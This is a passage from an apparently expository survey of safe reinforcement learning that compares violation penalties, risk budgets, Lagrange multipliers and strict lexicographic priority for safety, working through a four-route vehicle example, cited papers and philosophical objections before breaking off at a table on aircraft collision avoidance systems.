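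| 1,778 s | 81.1 | 31.8 | 32.4 | 31.8 | 60 | Routes 2 and 4 |
| 10,000 s | 410 | 114 | 90 | 40 | 60 | Route 4 |
| 40,000 s | 1,610 | 414 | 300 | 70 | 60 | Wait |

Route 2 takes 4 seconds longer than route 1 and lowers the risk by three percentage points, so it is the better choice when a violation is priced above 4/0.03, or about 133 s. Route 4 becomes better than route 2 above 16/0.009, or about 1,778 s. Route 2 is best between these two prices, a thirteenfold range, so a designer who can only guess the price will often make the same choice as one who knows it exactly.

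Route 3 is not best at any price, because it beats route 2 only at prices above 2,000 s and route 4 only at prices below 1,667 s. It is still Pareto-optimal, and an operator who finds a 1% risk too high and a 30-second trip too slow may prefer it. The weighted sum never selects route 3 because it lies on the slow side of the straight line between routes 2 and 4. For the same reason, a random mixture of those two routes can beat it.

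Small changes in the numbers can change this result. If the risk on route 4 were 0.3% instead of 0.1%, route 3 would be best at prices between 2,000 and 2,500 s. The result also depends on treating every second of delay as equally bad. If the designer penalizes the square of the travel time, because long delays are disproportionately annoying, route 3 is best at prices between 68,000 and about 83,000 s². A designer who keeps wanting an option that is not best at any price may be using the wrong measure of time.

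Waiting becomes the best option when the price of a violation exceeds 30,000 s, because the 0.1% risk on route 4 then adds more than the 30 s the route saves. A designer who raises the price for safety can therefore keep the vehicle from moving. The threshold rises to 90,000 s if a trip that never arrives counts as 120 s, and no finite price stops the vehicle if such a trip counts as infinite. The price of a violation therefore has little meaning until the designer also decides how much time to count for not arriving.

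### Turning a budget into a price

Many algorithms for violation budgets use prices internally. For a budget *b*, they form the *Lagrangian*

*L*(π, λ) = E_π[*T*] + λ (P_π(violation) − *b*),

where the *Lagrange multiplier* λ is zero or positive. For a fixed λ, the term −λ*b* is the same for every policy, so the policy that minimises *L* is the best policy at a violation price of λ. The algorithm raises λ while the policy exceeds the budget and lowers it while the policy has budget to spare.

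With these routes and a budget of 0.8%, any λ below 1,778 s leads the vehicle to take route 1 or 2, both of which exceed the budget, so λ rises. Any λ above 1,778 s leads to a risk below the budget, so λ falls. λ then oscillates around 1,778 s while the vehicle alternates between routes 2 and 4. The risk on route 2 is 0.2 percentage points above the budget and the risk on route 4 is 0.7 below it, so the adjustments balance when the vehicle makes seven trips on route 2 for every two on route 4, the same proportions as in the best random mixture.

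The multiplier also measures how trip time changes with the budget. Near a budget of 0.8%, each extra tenth of a percentage point of permitted risk saves about 1.8 seconds per trip. An operator should lower the budget if they think a violation is far worse than a delay of 1,778 seconds, and raise it if they think a violation is much less bad than that.

If the vehicle has to use a single route on every trip, applying the budget leads to route 3, but no price on violations does. Route 3 comes closest to the best score at a price of 1,778 s, where it is still 0.7 s worse than routes 2 and 4. An engineer who needs one fixed policy should therefore compare the candidates with the budget directly.

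Zhang and colleagues criticise multipliers for replacing the manual choice of a weight with an unstable search, in which the policy and the weight keep changing in response to each other. In their test with a simulated mass, the results of one such method varied widely between training runs. They suggest instability as the likely cause but did not isolate its effect.

A fixed price and a budget also respond differently when conditions change. Suppose fog doubles the risk on every route. At a price of 500 s, the vehicle takes route 2 in both clear weather and fog, so its risk rises from 1% to 2%. With a budget of 1% and a single route per trip, fog makes it switch from route 2 to route 4, which takes 30 seconds instead of 14. The price suits an operator who accepts more risk when staying safe takes more time, while the budget suits one who has promised to keep risk below a limit.

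One clear advantage of a price is that the best plan does not change partway through a trip. In the earlier example, with traffic on half of the trips, a budget allowed route 2 before departure but not once the vehicle was in traffic. With a price of 1,000 s, route 2 is the best choice at both points, because the chance of an empty road before departure halves both the expected delay and the expected risk.

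### The penalty that rules out every violation

A high enough price has the same effect as a ban if at least one safe policy exists and its cost is finite. Miller and colleagues calculate a price that is always sufficient in a simple class of systems. They replace the reward in every unsafe state with the penalty

*p* = −*r*_max / (γ^*n* (1 − γ)),

where *r*_max is the highest reward for one step and *n* is the number of states. The theorem assumes that *n* is finite, that every action has exactly one possible outcome and that no reward is negative. Under these conditions, a safe policy exists if and only if the best total with the penalty is zero or more. If it is, any stationary policy that achieves this total is also the best safe policy for the original rewards.

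The proof compares the largest total reward a policy could collect with the smallest discounted penalty for a violation. The total reward can never exceed *r*_max/(1 − γ). A stationary policy in such a system starts to repeat itself after at most *n* steps, because there are only *n* states. If it ever enters the unsafe set, it therefore does so at some step *k* below *n*. Discounting multiplies the penalty by γ^*k*, which is larger than γ^*n*, so the discounted penalty exceeds *r*_max/(1 − γ). The total reward minus the penalty is then negative, while a safe policy's total is at least zero.

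The condition on rewards rules out a reward of −1 for every step before arrival, but a designer can satisfy it by adding 1 to every reward. When runs never end and rewards are discounted, this raises every policy's total by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

The formula covers the worst case, so it often gives a much larger penalty than necessary. In the earlier one-way system with three states and γ = 0.9, it gives −13.7. The main controller earns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 in that system before entering the unsafe state permanently, and a penalty of only 0.24 per step is enough to outweigh those rewards. The formula's penalty has to be larger because it also covers systems that enter the unsafe set once, late in the run, and then go on earning rewards.

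The penalty grows quickly with the size of the system, as the following examples with *r*_max = 1 show.

| System | γ | *n* | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-way system | 0.9 | 3 | −13.7 |
| Car-following runs of 150 steps | 0.995 | 150 | −424 |
| Other vehicle runs of 400 steps | 0.995 | 400 | −1,485 |
| Constructed grid of 100 gaps and 100 closing speeds | 0.995 | 10,000 | −1.2 × 10²⁴ |

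The second and third rows use the settings Miller and colleagues used to train their switching policies. They replaced the number of states with the maximum number of steps in a run, which keeps the penalty manageable. But the proof then covers only violations within that many steps. A system that will operate for longer than its training runs needs a larger penalty or a separate argument for the remaining time.

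For systems with random outcomes, Miller and colleagues divide the penalty by the smallest probability of any path of length *n*. A violation that happens once in a million runs contributes a millionth of its penalty to the expected total, so the penalty must be a million times larger to have the same effect. With ten states and a smallest path probability of 10⁻¹⁰, the penalty is about −2 × 10¹². Such a small probability is realistic, since ten consecutive transitions with a probability of 10% each produce it.

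Setting a penalty that has the same effect as a ban requires a lower bound on the probabilities of outcomes, while the ban itself does not depend on their exact values. If the true probability of a fatal gust is a tenth of the assumed one, the calculated penalty may be too small, and the best policy under that penalty may risk the gust.

### Smaller penalties

Other results lead to smaller penalties by assuming more about the system or asking for less. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) treats a violation as permanent. Once the system is in an unsafe state, it stays there and receives a reward of −*K* at every step. The framework also assumes that after an unsafe action, the violation follows within *H* steps. The unsafe action then earns at most *r*_max for *H* steps and −*K* at every later step, while a safe action can be followed by at least *r*_min at every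 step for ever. The safe action is better whenever

*K* > (*r*_max − *r*_min)/γ^*H* − *r*_max.

With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.995 and *H* = 20, a penalty of 0.11 per step is enough. With *H* = 400, it has to be 6.4. The required penalty is small because the system also loses all later rewards after a violation. That assumption fits a crash, but not the routes, where the trip continues after the system records a violation.

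In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) look for a penalty that makes the probability of ending in an unsafe state as low as possible, even if it can't be zero. Their example is a chain of four states in which every step is penalised by 1. In the version without randomness, the unsafe state is one step from the start and the goal is two steps away, and reaching either one ends the run. If the step into the unsafe state is also penalised by only 1, the best policy takes it, because the run ends one step sooner. The best policy goes to the goal only if that penalty is larger than 2. If the last step to the goal often fails and has to be repeated, the penalty must be larger still, because ending the run early avoids more steps.

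Their general formula multiplies the range of the step rewards by the longest expected duration of a run among policies that are certain to finish. It then divides by the system's *controllability*, which is based on the smallest difference between two policies in the probability of a safe finish. If a violation ended the trip on the four routes, the range would be 1 per second, the longest expected duration about 30 s, and the smallest difference the 0.3 percentage points between routes 2 and 3. The formula would then give a penalty of 10,000 s, although about 1,800 s is enough to select route 4, the safest.

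Nangue Tasse and colleagues also claim that any smaller penalty makes the best policy unsafe, whatever the rewards, but the routes show that this claim is too strong. The formula is better understood as giving a penalty that works for every task with rewards in the given range, including the least favourable one.

### What large penalties do to learning

Planning with a large penalty is easy if the model is small and exact. Learning from sampled runs is harder because rare, large penalties make estimates of a policy's average return noisy. Suppose a policy has a violation in 1% of its runs and the penalty is 1,485. Leaving discounting aside, the penalty lowers the average return by about 15 units per run, with a standard deviation of about 148. It therefore takes some 22,000 runs to estimate this average loss with a standard error of 1 unit. If two policies differ by only a few units of reward,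 it takes many runs to tell which is better.

A penalty of 2 × 10¹² causes rounding problems. Neural networks usually store numbers in 32 bits, and near this value the numbers that can be stored are about 131,000 apart. Adding a reward of 1 leaves the total unchanged, so once the sum includes a penalty this large, it can't be used to distinguish a fast safe run from a slow one. Miller and colleagues mention the choice of number format as one reason to have an explicit formula. More precise numbers solve the rounding problem but not the sampling problem, since a violation with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ will almost certainly never occur in training.

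Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested more moderate penalties, from 0 to 5, on a grid with a lava cell, where a random move replaced the chosen one a quarter of the time. Small penalties led to more failures, and large ones slowed learning. Their algorithm doesn't need a penalty chosen in advance. It uses the difference between the highest and lowest values it has estimated so far, so the penalty grows as the controller gains experience. They report that it avoided unsafe states in robot simulations where methods with a cost limit often entered them. But the algorithm learns from entering unsafe states, so it should be used in a simulator or behind a monitor.

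### Pricing a failure to arrive

To penalize failure to reach the goal, Kolobov and colleagues begin with the obvious model, in which the system incurs a penalty *D* when it enters a dead end and the run stops. They then show that, under this model, a state with some chance of reaching the goal can score worse than a state with none.

In their example, a state has only one action. It leads to the goal with a small probability ε and to a dead end otherwise, and it costs ε(*D* + 1). The expected cost from that state is

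ε(*D* + 1) + (1 − ε)*D* = *D* + ε.

With *D* = 100 and ε = 0.1, the action costs 10.1 and the expected penalty is 90, for a total of 100.1, while a dead end costs 100. A planner that minimises cost would therefore enter a dead end rather than a state from which it could still reach the goal. Raising *D* does not help, because the cost of the action in the example rises with it, and the total always exceeds the cost of a dead end by ε.

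Kolobov and colleagues repair the model with the cap described earlier, which lets the system give up at a cost of *D*, so no state can cost more than a dead end. Mathematically, the cap gives every state an extra action that costs *D* and leads straight to the goal. The goal can then be reached with certainty from every state, so the problem becomes an ordinary stochastic shortest path problem that standard algorithms can solve.

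They compare giving up to missing a concert in another city. A business jet would almost certainly arrive in time, while a cheap flight with a connection might not. If missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket, the cheap flight is the sensible choice. The model also requires that the machine be able to give up whenever the planner chooses to. A delivery vehicle can usually park, but an aircraft with little fuel cannot stop in mid-air, so a model that lets it give up for a fixed penalty would underestimate how bad it is to run low on fuel in flight.

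The repair does not make the probability of arrival part of the objective. In the example with *D* = 4 from the discussion of arrival times, the risky action fails half the time and has an expected cost of 1 + *D*/2, while the certain action never fails and has an expected cost of 3. The two therefore tie at *D* = 4, and the risky action is better at any smaller *D* and worse at any larger one. At the tie, an algorithm might return either policy, and the expected cost would not reveal which. Kolobov and colleagues prove that a large enough *D* always gives the same policies as a strict priority for reaching the goal. They know of no principled way to choose *D*, but say that a sufficient value is usually easy to guess from the problem. As a simple precaution, an engineer can solve the problem again with *D* doubled and see whether the probability of arrival changes.

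### Weighted sums against direct optimisation

*Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Ge and Fan, 2024) tests whether a learning method does better without a weighted sum. The task is to reach a goal at the lowest total cost, usually energy, without entering an unsafe set. The paper's method, RC-PPO, adds to the state a flag that records whether the system has entered the unsafe set and an allowance that shrinks by the cost of each step. A run succeeds if the system reaches the goal without having entered the unsafe set and the allowance has not fallen below zero.

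The method first learns a policy for a range of starting allowances. It then searches for the smallest allowance that still lets the system succeed, which is the lowest possible cost. Nobody has to choose a weight or a budget, because the search finds the budget.

Four of the six simulated tasks were versions of the robot, aircraft and legged-machine tasks described under violation budgets. The other two were swinging up a pendulum and steering a small drone through wind in a city. So and colleagues compared RC-PPO with methods that put a fixed weight on cost, methods that adjust a multiplier to meet a cost budget, and a method that pursued the goal regardless of cost. When the other methods received a reward only at the goal, they rarely reached it, and higher weights on cost made them reach it even less often. When they also received rewards for getting closer, the best of them reached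 the goal about as often as RC-PPO, but RC-PPO's cumulative cost was up to 57% lower.

The pendulum results depend heavily on the weight placed on cost. PPO and SAC, both standard learning algorithms, use a weight of 0.1 or 10 here, while RESPO adjusts a multiplier. The costs that So and colleagues list are "additional" costs, so the gaps are not comparable with the 57%.

| Method | Runs that reach the goal | Additional cost | Additional cost with strong noise |
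| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RC-PPO | 100% | 35.3 | 132.9 |
| RESPO | 100% | 92.0 | 179.2 |
| PPO, low weight | 100% | 97.7 | 150.2 |
| PPO, high weight | 31% | not listed | not listed |
| SAC, low weight | 100% | 156.3 | 270.5 |
| SAC, high weight | 21% | not listed | not listed |

With the low weight, both algorithms reached the goal but wasted energy. With the high weight, they saved energy by failing to reach the goal most of the time, much like a vehicle that parks because the penalty for violations is too high. Strong noise in the controls removed most of RC-PPO's advantage over PPO. This is unsurprising because RC-PPO's theory assumes that every action has one certain outcome.

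To check whether they had chosen bad weights, So and colleagues trained PPO with 75 combinations of a reward for arrival, a penalty for each step outside the goal and a weight on energy. RC-PPO did better than the best trade-offs among the 75. This is strong evidence that tuning the weights is not a remedy in this setting, but weaker evidence against weighted sums in general. Every combination had a penalty of at least 1 per step and so rewarded speed, while the comparison measured only energy and arrival. On the pendulum, the policy that uses the least energy swings back and forth for longer before it reaches the top, so a penalty per step discourages it. When the aim is to minimise time, as it is for the routes, a penalty per step encourages the intended behaviour.

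So and colleagues also construct a small example in which no weight works. The system starts in state A or state B with equal probability.

| Start | Action | Result | Cost | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Left | Goal 1 | 10 | 10 |
| A | Right | Goal 2 | 20 | 20 |
| B | Left | Goal 3 | 30 | 20 |
| B | Right | No goal | 0 | 0 |

The cheapest way to reach a goal every time is to go left from both states, at an average cost of 20. If the objective is the reward minus *w* times the cost, going left from A is best only when *w* is above 1, and going left from B is best only when *w* is below 2/3. No weight satisfies both conditions. A budget of 20 for the average cost fails too. The best policy under it always goes right from A and goes left from B only two times in three, so it deliberately misses the goal in a sixth of all runs. Its average reward is 16.7, compared with 15 for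 the policy that always arrives. (The paper prints 23.3, but this doesn't affect the argument.)

The example depends on giving the goals different rewards. If all three were worth 20, any weight between 0 and 2/3 would select the right policy. According to So and colleagues, finding suitable rewards requires knowing the best policy in advance. But a designer can give equally good outcomes equal rewards without knowing that policy. The example therefore shows the danger of careless rewards more than it proves that weights cannot work. Discounting can also make the rewards for equally good outcomes unequal without the designer noticing, even when every goal is assigned the same reward.

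RC-PPO can give the same score to two policies that fail to reach the goal, even if one crashes and the other stops safely, which is a weakness that matters for monitors. Pan and colleagues have since extended the approach to random systems by requiring a minimum probability of success, as described under violation budgets. The learned filter of Zhang and colleagues removes safety from the main controller's objective. In their circle task, the filtered controller had no violations, while every method they compared it with had some, including those with fixed penalties.

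Moving safety into a filter does not remove the need to choose a penalty for violations, because the filter's own objective contains a weight on predicted harm. Zhang and colleagues varied this weight in the test with the simulated mass. At the chosen weight, every run that could stay safe did so. Half the weight was nearly as good, at 99.99%, but with a quarter of it only 0.01% of runs were safe. Doubling the weight kept every run safe and lowered the return only from −220.6 to −221.4, so it made sense to err on the high side in that task. Doing the same on the routes would hurt progress much more, because a very high penalty stops the vehicle.

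## Strict priority for safety and the search for a common scale

A designer who prices violations has to decide how many seconds one violation is worth. *Strict priority* for safety needs no such number. The designer compares policies by safety alone and looks at time only when two policies are equally safe. If *R*(π) is the risk of a policy and *T* the time to goal, policy π beats policy π′ when

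*R*(π) < *R*(π′), or *R*(π) = *R*(π′) and E_π[*T*] < E_π′[*T*].

This is a *lexicographic* order. Dictionaries sort words in the same way, using the second letter only for words that share the first.

If some policies have zero risk, strict priority and a ban both select the fastest of them. If every policy carries some risk, a ban rules them all out, while strict priority selects the policy with the lowest risk, however high that is.

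### Three first objectives for the same routes

The result depends heavily on what the designer puts first.

| First objective | Options that tie for best | Choice after comparing times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Least chance of a violation | Wait | Wait |
| Greatest chance of arriving without a violation | Route 4 | Route 4 |
| Greatest chance of arriving, with or without a violation | Routes 1 to 4 | Route 1 |

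Under strict priority for safety, waiting ranks above route 4 because it has no risk of a violation, and the infinite time it takes is never considered. If the vehicle also has to arrive, waiting scores 0% and route 4 scores 99.9%. If violations don't affect arrival, all four routes score 100%, so the fastest ranks first even though it is the most dangerous.

Scoring policies by their chance of arriving without a violation still makes a stall as bad as a crash. A designer can avoid this by first discarding every policy that arrives on fewer than, say, 99% of trips, and then giving strict priority to minimizing the risk of a violation among the rest. On the four routes, this rule discards waiting and selects route 4.

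### An infinite penalty, solved in two stages

Kolobov and colleagues apply strict priority to problems in which failure is irreversible. In their example, an expedition up Mount Everest, every plan carries some risk of death, and the climbers may give their lives infinite value. An infinite penalty for failure makes the expected cost of every plan infinite, so the model ranks plans by their probability of reaching the goal and breaks ties by the expected cost of the runs that reach it. If a violation wrecked the vehicle, this model would select route 4.

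The first stage of the solution finds *M*(*s*), the highest probability of reaching the goal from each state *s*. It is 1 in the goal set, and elsewhere it satisfies

*M*(*s*) = max over actions *a* of Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *M*(*s*′), summed over next states *s*′.

This equation can have several solutions. For a dead-end state whose only action leads back to itself, it reduces to *M*(*s*) = *M*(*s*), which is true for any number. The algorithm therefore looks for groups of states in which the system could stay forever and corrects their values.

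The second stage removes the dead ends and every action that does not achieve *M*(*s*). It then minimises the expected cost of successful runs. Since these runs pass more often through promising states, it replaces each transition probability with

*P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × *M*(*s*′) / *M*(*s*).

Suppose an action takes 5 seconds and is equally likely to lead to a state with a 90% chance of success or one with a 30% chance. The chance of success before the action is 60%, and three quarters of the successful runs pass through the better state (0.5 × 0.9 / 0.6). If successful runs take another 10 seconds from the better state and 50 seconds from the worse one, their expected time is 5 + 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 50 = 25 seconds.

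The first stage cannot rule out waiting in a safe place, because a vehicle that waits now may still arrive later with the same probability. The second stage rules it out only because each second adds to the cost. In the earlier example from Miller and colleagues, the system instead earned more reward each time it postponed its visit to the goal, so there is still no best policy even if arrival has strict priority over reward.

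### When a finite penalty gives the same policies

Kolobov and colleagues state that for any fixed problem with finitely many states and actions, there is a threshold above which every finite penalty *D* for failure gives the same best policies as an infinite penalty. This is because a finite problem has finitely many deterministic stationary policies, so among those that fall short of the highest probability of success, there is a smallest shortfall δ. If such a policy can save at most *K* in cost, any penalty above *K*/δ outweighs the saving.

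This argument covers the probability of success, but the tie-break can still differ, because the infinite-penalty model averages cost over successful runs only, while a finite penalty is added to the cost of all runs. Suppose a vehicle has two plans that each succeed 55% of the time. The first is a single 20-second attempt. The second is to drive to a junction. Half the time the road from there is clear, and the vehicle reaches the goal after 10 seconds in total. Otherwise it has to take a track, which brings the total to 100 seconds and leads to the goal only one time in ten. Successful runs of the junction plan average 18.2 seconds, so strict priority selects it. Including failures, its runs average 55 seconds, so every large finite penalty selects the single attempt. The theorem therefore seems too strong as stated, though it holds for the more important objective.

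Kolobov and colleagues compared the two approaches on 21 problems from planning competitions, 6 from the Exploding Blocks World domain and 15 from the Drive domain. Most of the problems had dead ends that no policy could be sure to avoid. In every problem, a penalty of 500 produced a policy that was best under both models, at least ten times faster than the two-stage method. Raising the penalty to 500 million changed the solution time by a factor of at most 1.5. This depended on software that recognised most dead ends in advance, and without it solution times rose by orders of magnitude.

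The two-stage method did worst, compared with the penalty method, on problems where some policy was certain to reach the goal. Its first stage had to build a graph of every state the system could reach to confirm that such a policy existed. The experiment therefore compares two particular algorithms, and Kolobov and colleagues leave open whether strict priority is harder to compute in principle.

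The bound *K*/δ helps explain why Kolobov and colleagues found no principled way to choose the penalty. A value that works on 21 problems may fail on the next. If a violation wrecks the vehicle at the end of its route, route 2 is best under a penalty of 500 seconds, while route 4 is best under strict priority. Both rules give the same route only if the penalty exceeds about 1,778 seconds. If a safer route takes one second longer and lowers the risk by one in a million, the penalty must exceed a million seconds for that route to be chosen. Since the difference in risk can be arbitrarily small, no penalty is large enough for every problem.

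Even a single problem may have no threshold when the choice is continuous. Suppose a vehicle can choose any travel time *T* of at least 2 seconds, and its risk of a violation is 1/*T*². If a violation counts as much as 1,000 seconds of travel, the best travel time is 12.6 seconds. If it counts as much as a million seconds, the best travel time is 126 seconds. Under strict priority there is no best travel time, because a slower trip is always safer.

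### Why strict priority does not fit on one scale

The penalty results concern one problem at a time. A more general question is whether a single number can express both objectives before anyone knows which problem the system will face. Expected utility theory, which von Neumann and Morgenstern put into axiomatic form in the 1940s, gives exact conditions for this. It deals with preferences between *lotteries*, which are probability distributions over outcomes. A person's preferences match the expected value of a single number if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

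- *Completeness*: the person can compare any two lotteries, if only to call them equally good.
- *Transitivity*: someone who prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C* also prefers *A* to *C*.
- *Independence*: mixing *A* and *B* with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, does not change which is better.
- *Continuity*: if *A* is at least as good as *B*, and *B* at least as good as *C*, then for some probability *p* the lottery *pA* + (1 − *p*)*C* is exactly as good as *B*.

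Let *A* be a safe arrival after 10 seconds, *B* a safe arrival after 20 seconds, and *C* an arrival after 10 seconds with a violation. A lottery gives *A* with probability *p* and *C* otherwise. A designer who treats a violation as equivalent to 1,000 seconds of delay is indifferent between the lottery and *B* at *p* = 99%, because a 1% risk of violation then counts as much as the 10 seconds saved. Conversely, anyone who is indifferent at 99% treats a violation as equivalent to 1,000 seconds. Under strict priority for the lowest risk, *B* is better for every *p* below 1, even 99.9999%, because it has no risk. At *p* = 1 the lottery is the same as *A*, which is better than *B*. No value of *p* produces indifference, so continuity fails.

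Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, turn this pattern into an axiom called "Safety First", which states that any positive chance of a particular unsafe outcome makes a lottery worse than every safe lottery. They build on Hausner's 1954 theorem that preferences satisfying the other three axioms can be represented by a list of numbers compared in lexicographic order. Hausner's theorem doesn't specify the length of the list, but Shakerinava and colleagues prove that under "Safety First", with continuity still holding among safe outcomes, two numbers are enough, one for the probability of safety and one for everything else.

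If risk and time can take any value in a range, no numerical score can rank policies correctly under strict priority, even one that isn't an expected value. Suppose a function *f* gave a higher number to every better combination of risk and time. At each level of risk, a 10-second trip would score higher than a 20-second one, so there would be a gap between the two scores. The gaps for different levels of risk couldn't overlap, because even the slowest trip at a lower risk beats the fastest at a higher one. Each gap would contain at least one fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as levels of risk. That is impossible, because a range of real numbers contains more numbers than there are fractions.

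This obstacle disappears when there are finitely many options, because a designer can number them from worst to best. A large penalty can therefore work in a finite problem, even though no single scale works in general. Shakerinava and colleagues agree that a simpler single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

### The reward hypothesis

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, usually relies on a single numerical reward. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that maximising the expected total of this reward captures everything we mean by goals. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) examine exactly what the hypothesis assumes. They prove that a reward based only on the latest step can express a set of preferences if and only if they satisfy the four axioms and a fifth. The fifth axiom fixes how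 much an earlier event changes the strength of later preferences, which determines the discount factor.

On this account, no reward function can capture strict priority for safety, because strict priority violates continuity. The result doesn't show that a designer should accept continuity. Someone who thinks no saving of time can justify any avoidable risk rejects the axiom, perhaps deliberately.

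Bowling and colleagues also show that a violation budget can break both independence and continuity. To see how independence can fail, suppose the budget is 0.8%. Route 3 is then better than route 2, because route 2's 1% risk exceeds the budget. Now suppose the vehicle takes route 4 on half of its trips.

| Mixture | Mean time | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half route 3, half route 4 | 25 s | 0.4% |
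| Half route 2, half route 4 | 22 s | 0.55% |

Both mixtures are within the budget, and the one with route 2 is faster, so the preference reverses.

When a constraint applies to an average over all runs, the best behaviour in one state can depend on how often runs start in another. Szepesvári (2020) gives an example in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. A system starts in a left or a right state. Moving from left to right earns a reward of 1 but lowers a second measure by 1, and the average of that measure must not fall below zero. Starting on the right earns 1 on both. If 60% of runs start on the left, the best policy stays there with probability 1/3. If 80% do, it stays with probability 3/4.

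Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a finite problem with lexicographic rewards, which express strict priority, has a policy that needs no randomness and is best from every starting state. The best action therefore does not depend on where other runs start. They attribute this difference from budgeted problems to independence, which strict priority respects and a budget does not. But their proof assumes that both objectives are discounted, whereas their model of a single unsafe outcome leaves the probability of safety undiscounted. The theorem therefore doesn't directly cover operation without a time limit in which a late violation counts as much as an early one.

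Szepesvári argues that finding the right penalty weight does not reduce a budget to a single reward, because several policies tie at that weight and some of them exceed the budget, as route 2 does at 1,778 seconds. He still finds single-reward methods useful as one part of a larger algorithm that keeps adjusting the weight. In his small simulation, the policy settled when the weight changed faster than the policy. When the weight changed more slowly, as it does in nearly all the learning papers he had seen that adjust the two at different speeds, the policy kept swinging between extremes.

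Other work finds limits unrelated to safety. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) shows that no reward based on the current state and action can express certain tasks, and gives an efficient way to detect them. Bowling and colleagues discuss one such task, in which a system must take different actions in two states but may choose which action to take in each. Letting the system remember its earlier choice solves this problem but does not help with strict priority, because memory does not create a point of indifference between a delay and a violation. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) likewise finds that a broad class of goals, including constrained problems, does not reduce to a fixed reward.

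### Comparing safety and reward without adding them

*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, October 2026) compares the two objectives directly by giving each action a joint value. Leaving discounting aside, this value is the smaller of the estimated total future reward and the estimated smallest future safety margin. The margin is negative if the system will enter the unsafe set, and rewards are never negative. If the estimates are accurate, a safe action therefore always has a higher value than an unsafe one, as it would under strict priority.

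The choice among safe actions, however, depends on the margin's units. Suppose one action has a reward of 50 and a margin of 3 m, and another has a reward of 20 and a margin of 5 m. The joint values are 3 and 5, so the system picks the second, more cautious action. With margins in centimetres, the joint values are 50 and 20, so it picks the first. Rao and colleagues include a scaling function that matches the margin to the size of the rewards. Whoever sets that function decides how much reward an extra metre of clearance is worth, so the method still needs a common scale for safe actions.

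### Objections to absolute priority under risk

Philosophers have debated strict priorities mainly as a feature of moral rules. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, ask how an absolute prohibition on killing innocent people applies when nobody is sure who is innocent. In their central case, a skier is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people, and it is unclear whether the skier means to. The only way to save the ten is to shoot the skier.

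If the prohibition applies whenever there is any chance of innocence, nobody may ever shoot. The same reasoning would rule out most ordinary activities, since driving to a shop carries some chance of killing a pedestrian. If the prohibition applies only when innocence is certain, it will almost never apply, because almost nothing is certain.

A strict priority for safety is similarly demanding. If avoiding a violation always comes first, a route that takes a week with a 0.0999% risk beats route 4, which takes 30 seconds with a 0.1% risk. Few operators would accept that, and anyone who rejects it has some exchange rate between risk and time, even if they can't state it.

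Estimation error makes the problem worse. After a million test runs, an estimate of a 0.1% risk still has a standard error of about 0.003 percentage points, thirty times the difference between these two routes, so chance would decide which route looks safer. Estimated risks are rarely exactly equal, so time would hardly ever count. Strict priority makes more sense when a proof shows that many policies have zero risk in the model, because time then decides among them.

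An obvious compromise is to forbid an action only if its risk exceeds a threshold. The standard objection is that such a rule can permit each of two actions but forbid doing both. Suppose the rule permits shooting a skier when the chance that the skier is innocent is below 5%, and two skiers on separate slopes each have an independent 4% chance of being innocent. The rule permits each shot, but firing both carries a 7.8% chance of killing at least one innocent person, so the rule forbids firing both if it also applies to the two shots together.

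A monitor that checks one manoeuvre at a time has the same problem. With a limit of 0.8%, it allows two manoeuvres that each carry a 0.5% risk, or about 1% in total. An engineer could make almost any trip pass such a monitor by dividing it into small enough steps.

### Thresholds on whole plans and other replies

One reply is to apply the threshold to the whole plan. The vehicle may then make either manoeuvre but not both, and dividing the trip into smaller steps doesn't change the result. This removes the contradiction, but whether a manoeuvre is acceptable now depends on what else the vehicle will do. Someone also has to decide what counts as one plan. If a plan covers everything an operator does in a year, a company with a thousand vehicles has to run each of them far more cautiously than a company with one, and could relax the limit on each vehicle by splitting into smaller companies.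 A trip or a service life is a less arbitrary unit because it doesn't depend on who owns the vehicle.

With a threshold on whole plans, safety no longer has strict priority, because only time counts below the limit. The vehicle therefore takes route 3, which is 10 seconds faster than route 4 but has seven times the risk. The rule is equivalent to a violation budget, and the designer again has to justify a number.

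Other philosophers keep the strict priority but treat very small risks as zero. With a cut-off of one in a million, a driver may go to the shop if the risk is lower than that. Strict priority then no longer forbids everything, but the cut-off does not help with the example of the week-long route, because both risks in that example are far above it. A cut-off for single actions can also permit a long series of tiny risks that add up to a large one, so it too has to apply to whole plans.

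A more cautious proposal relies on *stochastic dominance*. One option dominates another if, for every possible outcome, it is at least as likely to produce a result at least that good, and for some outcome it is more likely to. This rule permits some risk without specifying how much time avoiding a violation is worth. But it permits too much on the routes, because it leaves all five original options unranked, just as Pareto-optimality does. For example, route 2 is more likely than route 4 to arrive safely within 14 seconds, but route 4 is more likely to avoid a violation, so neither dominates.

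Engineers can also loosen the priority. Shakerinava and colleagues mention a 2015 algorithm by Wray and colleagues that allows some *slack* in each objective. A designer might accept every policy whose risk is within 0.7 percentage points of the lowest achievable risk, then pick the fastest. If arrival is required, route 4 has the lowest risk, 0.1%, so the limit is 0.8% and the vehicle takes route 3. Unlike a fixed budget, this rule always allows at least one policy, even when fog raises every risk. But the limit depends on which routes are available. If route 4 closes, the lowest risk becomes 0.7%, the limit rises to 1.4%, and the vehicle switches from route 3 to the riskier route 2, even though it wasn't using route 4.

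## Setting the balance in practice: aircraft collision avoidance

No theorem determines how large budgets, penalties and slack should be. Aviation engineers have had to choose these values for real aircraft, and they did so differently for three of their systems.

| System | What it does in an emergency | Performance it should not spoil | What sets the balance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TCAS II, on airliners | Tells the pilots to climb or descend | Routine flight with few needless alerts | Altitude limits |
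| ACAS X, its successor | Tells the pilots to climb or descend | Routine flight with few needless alerts or changes of instruction | Prices |
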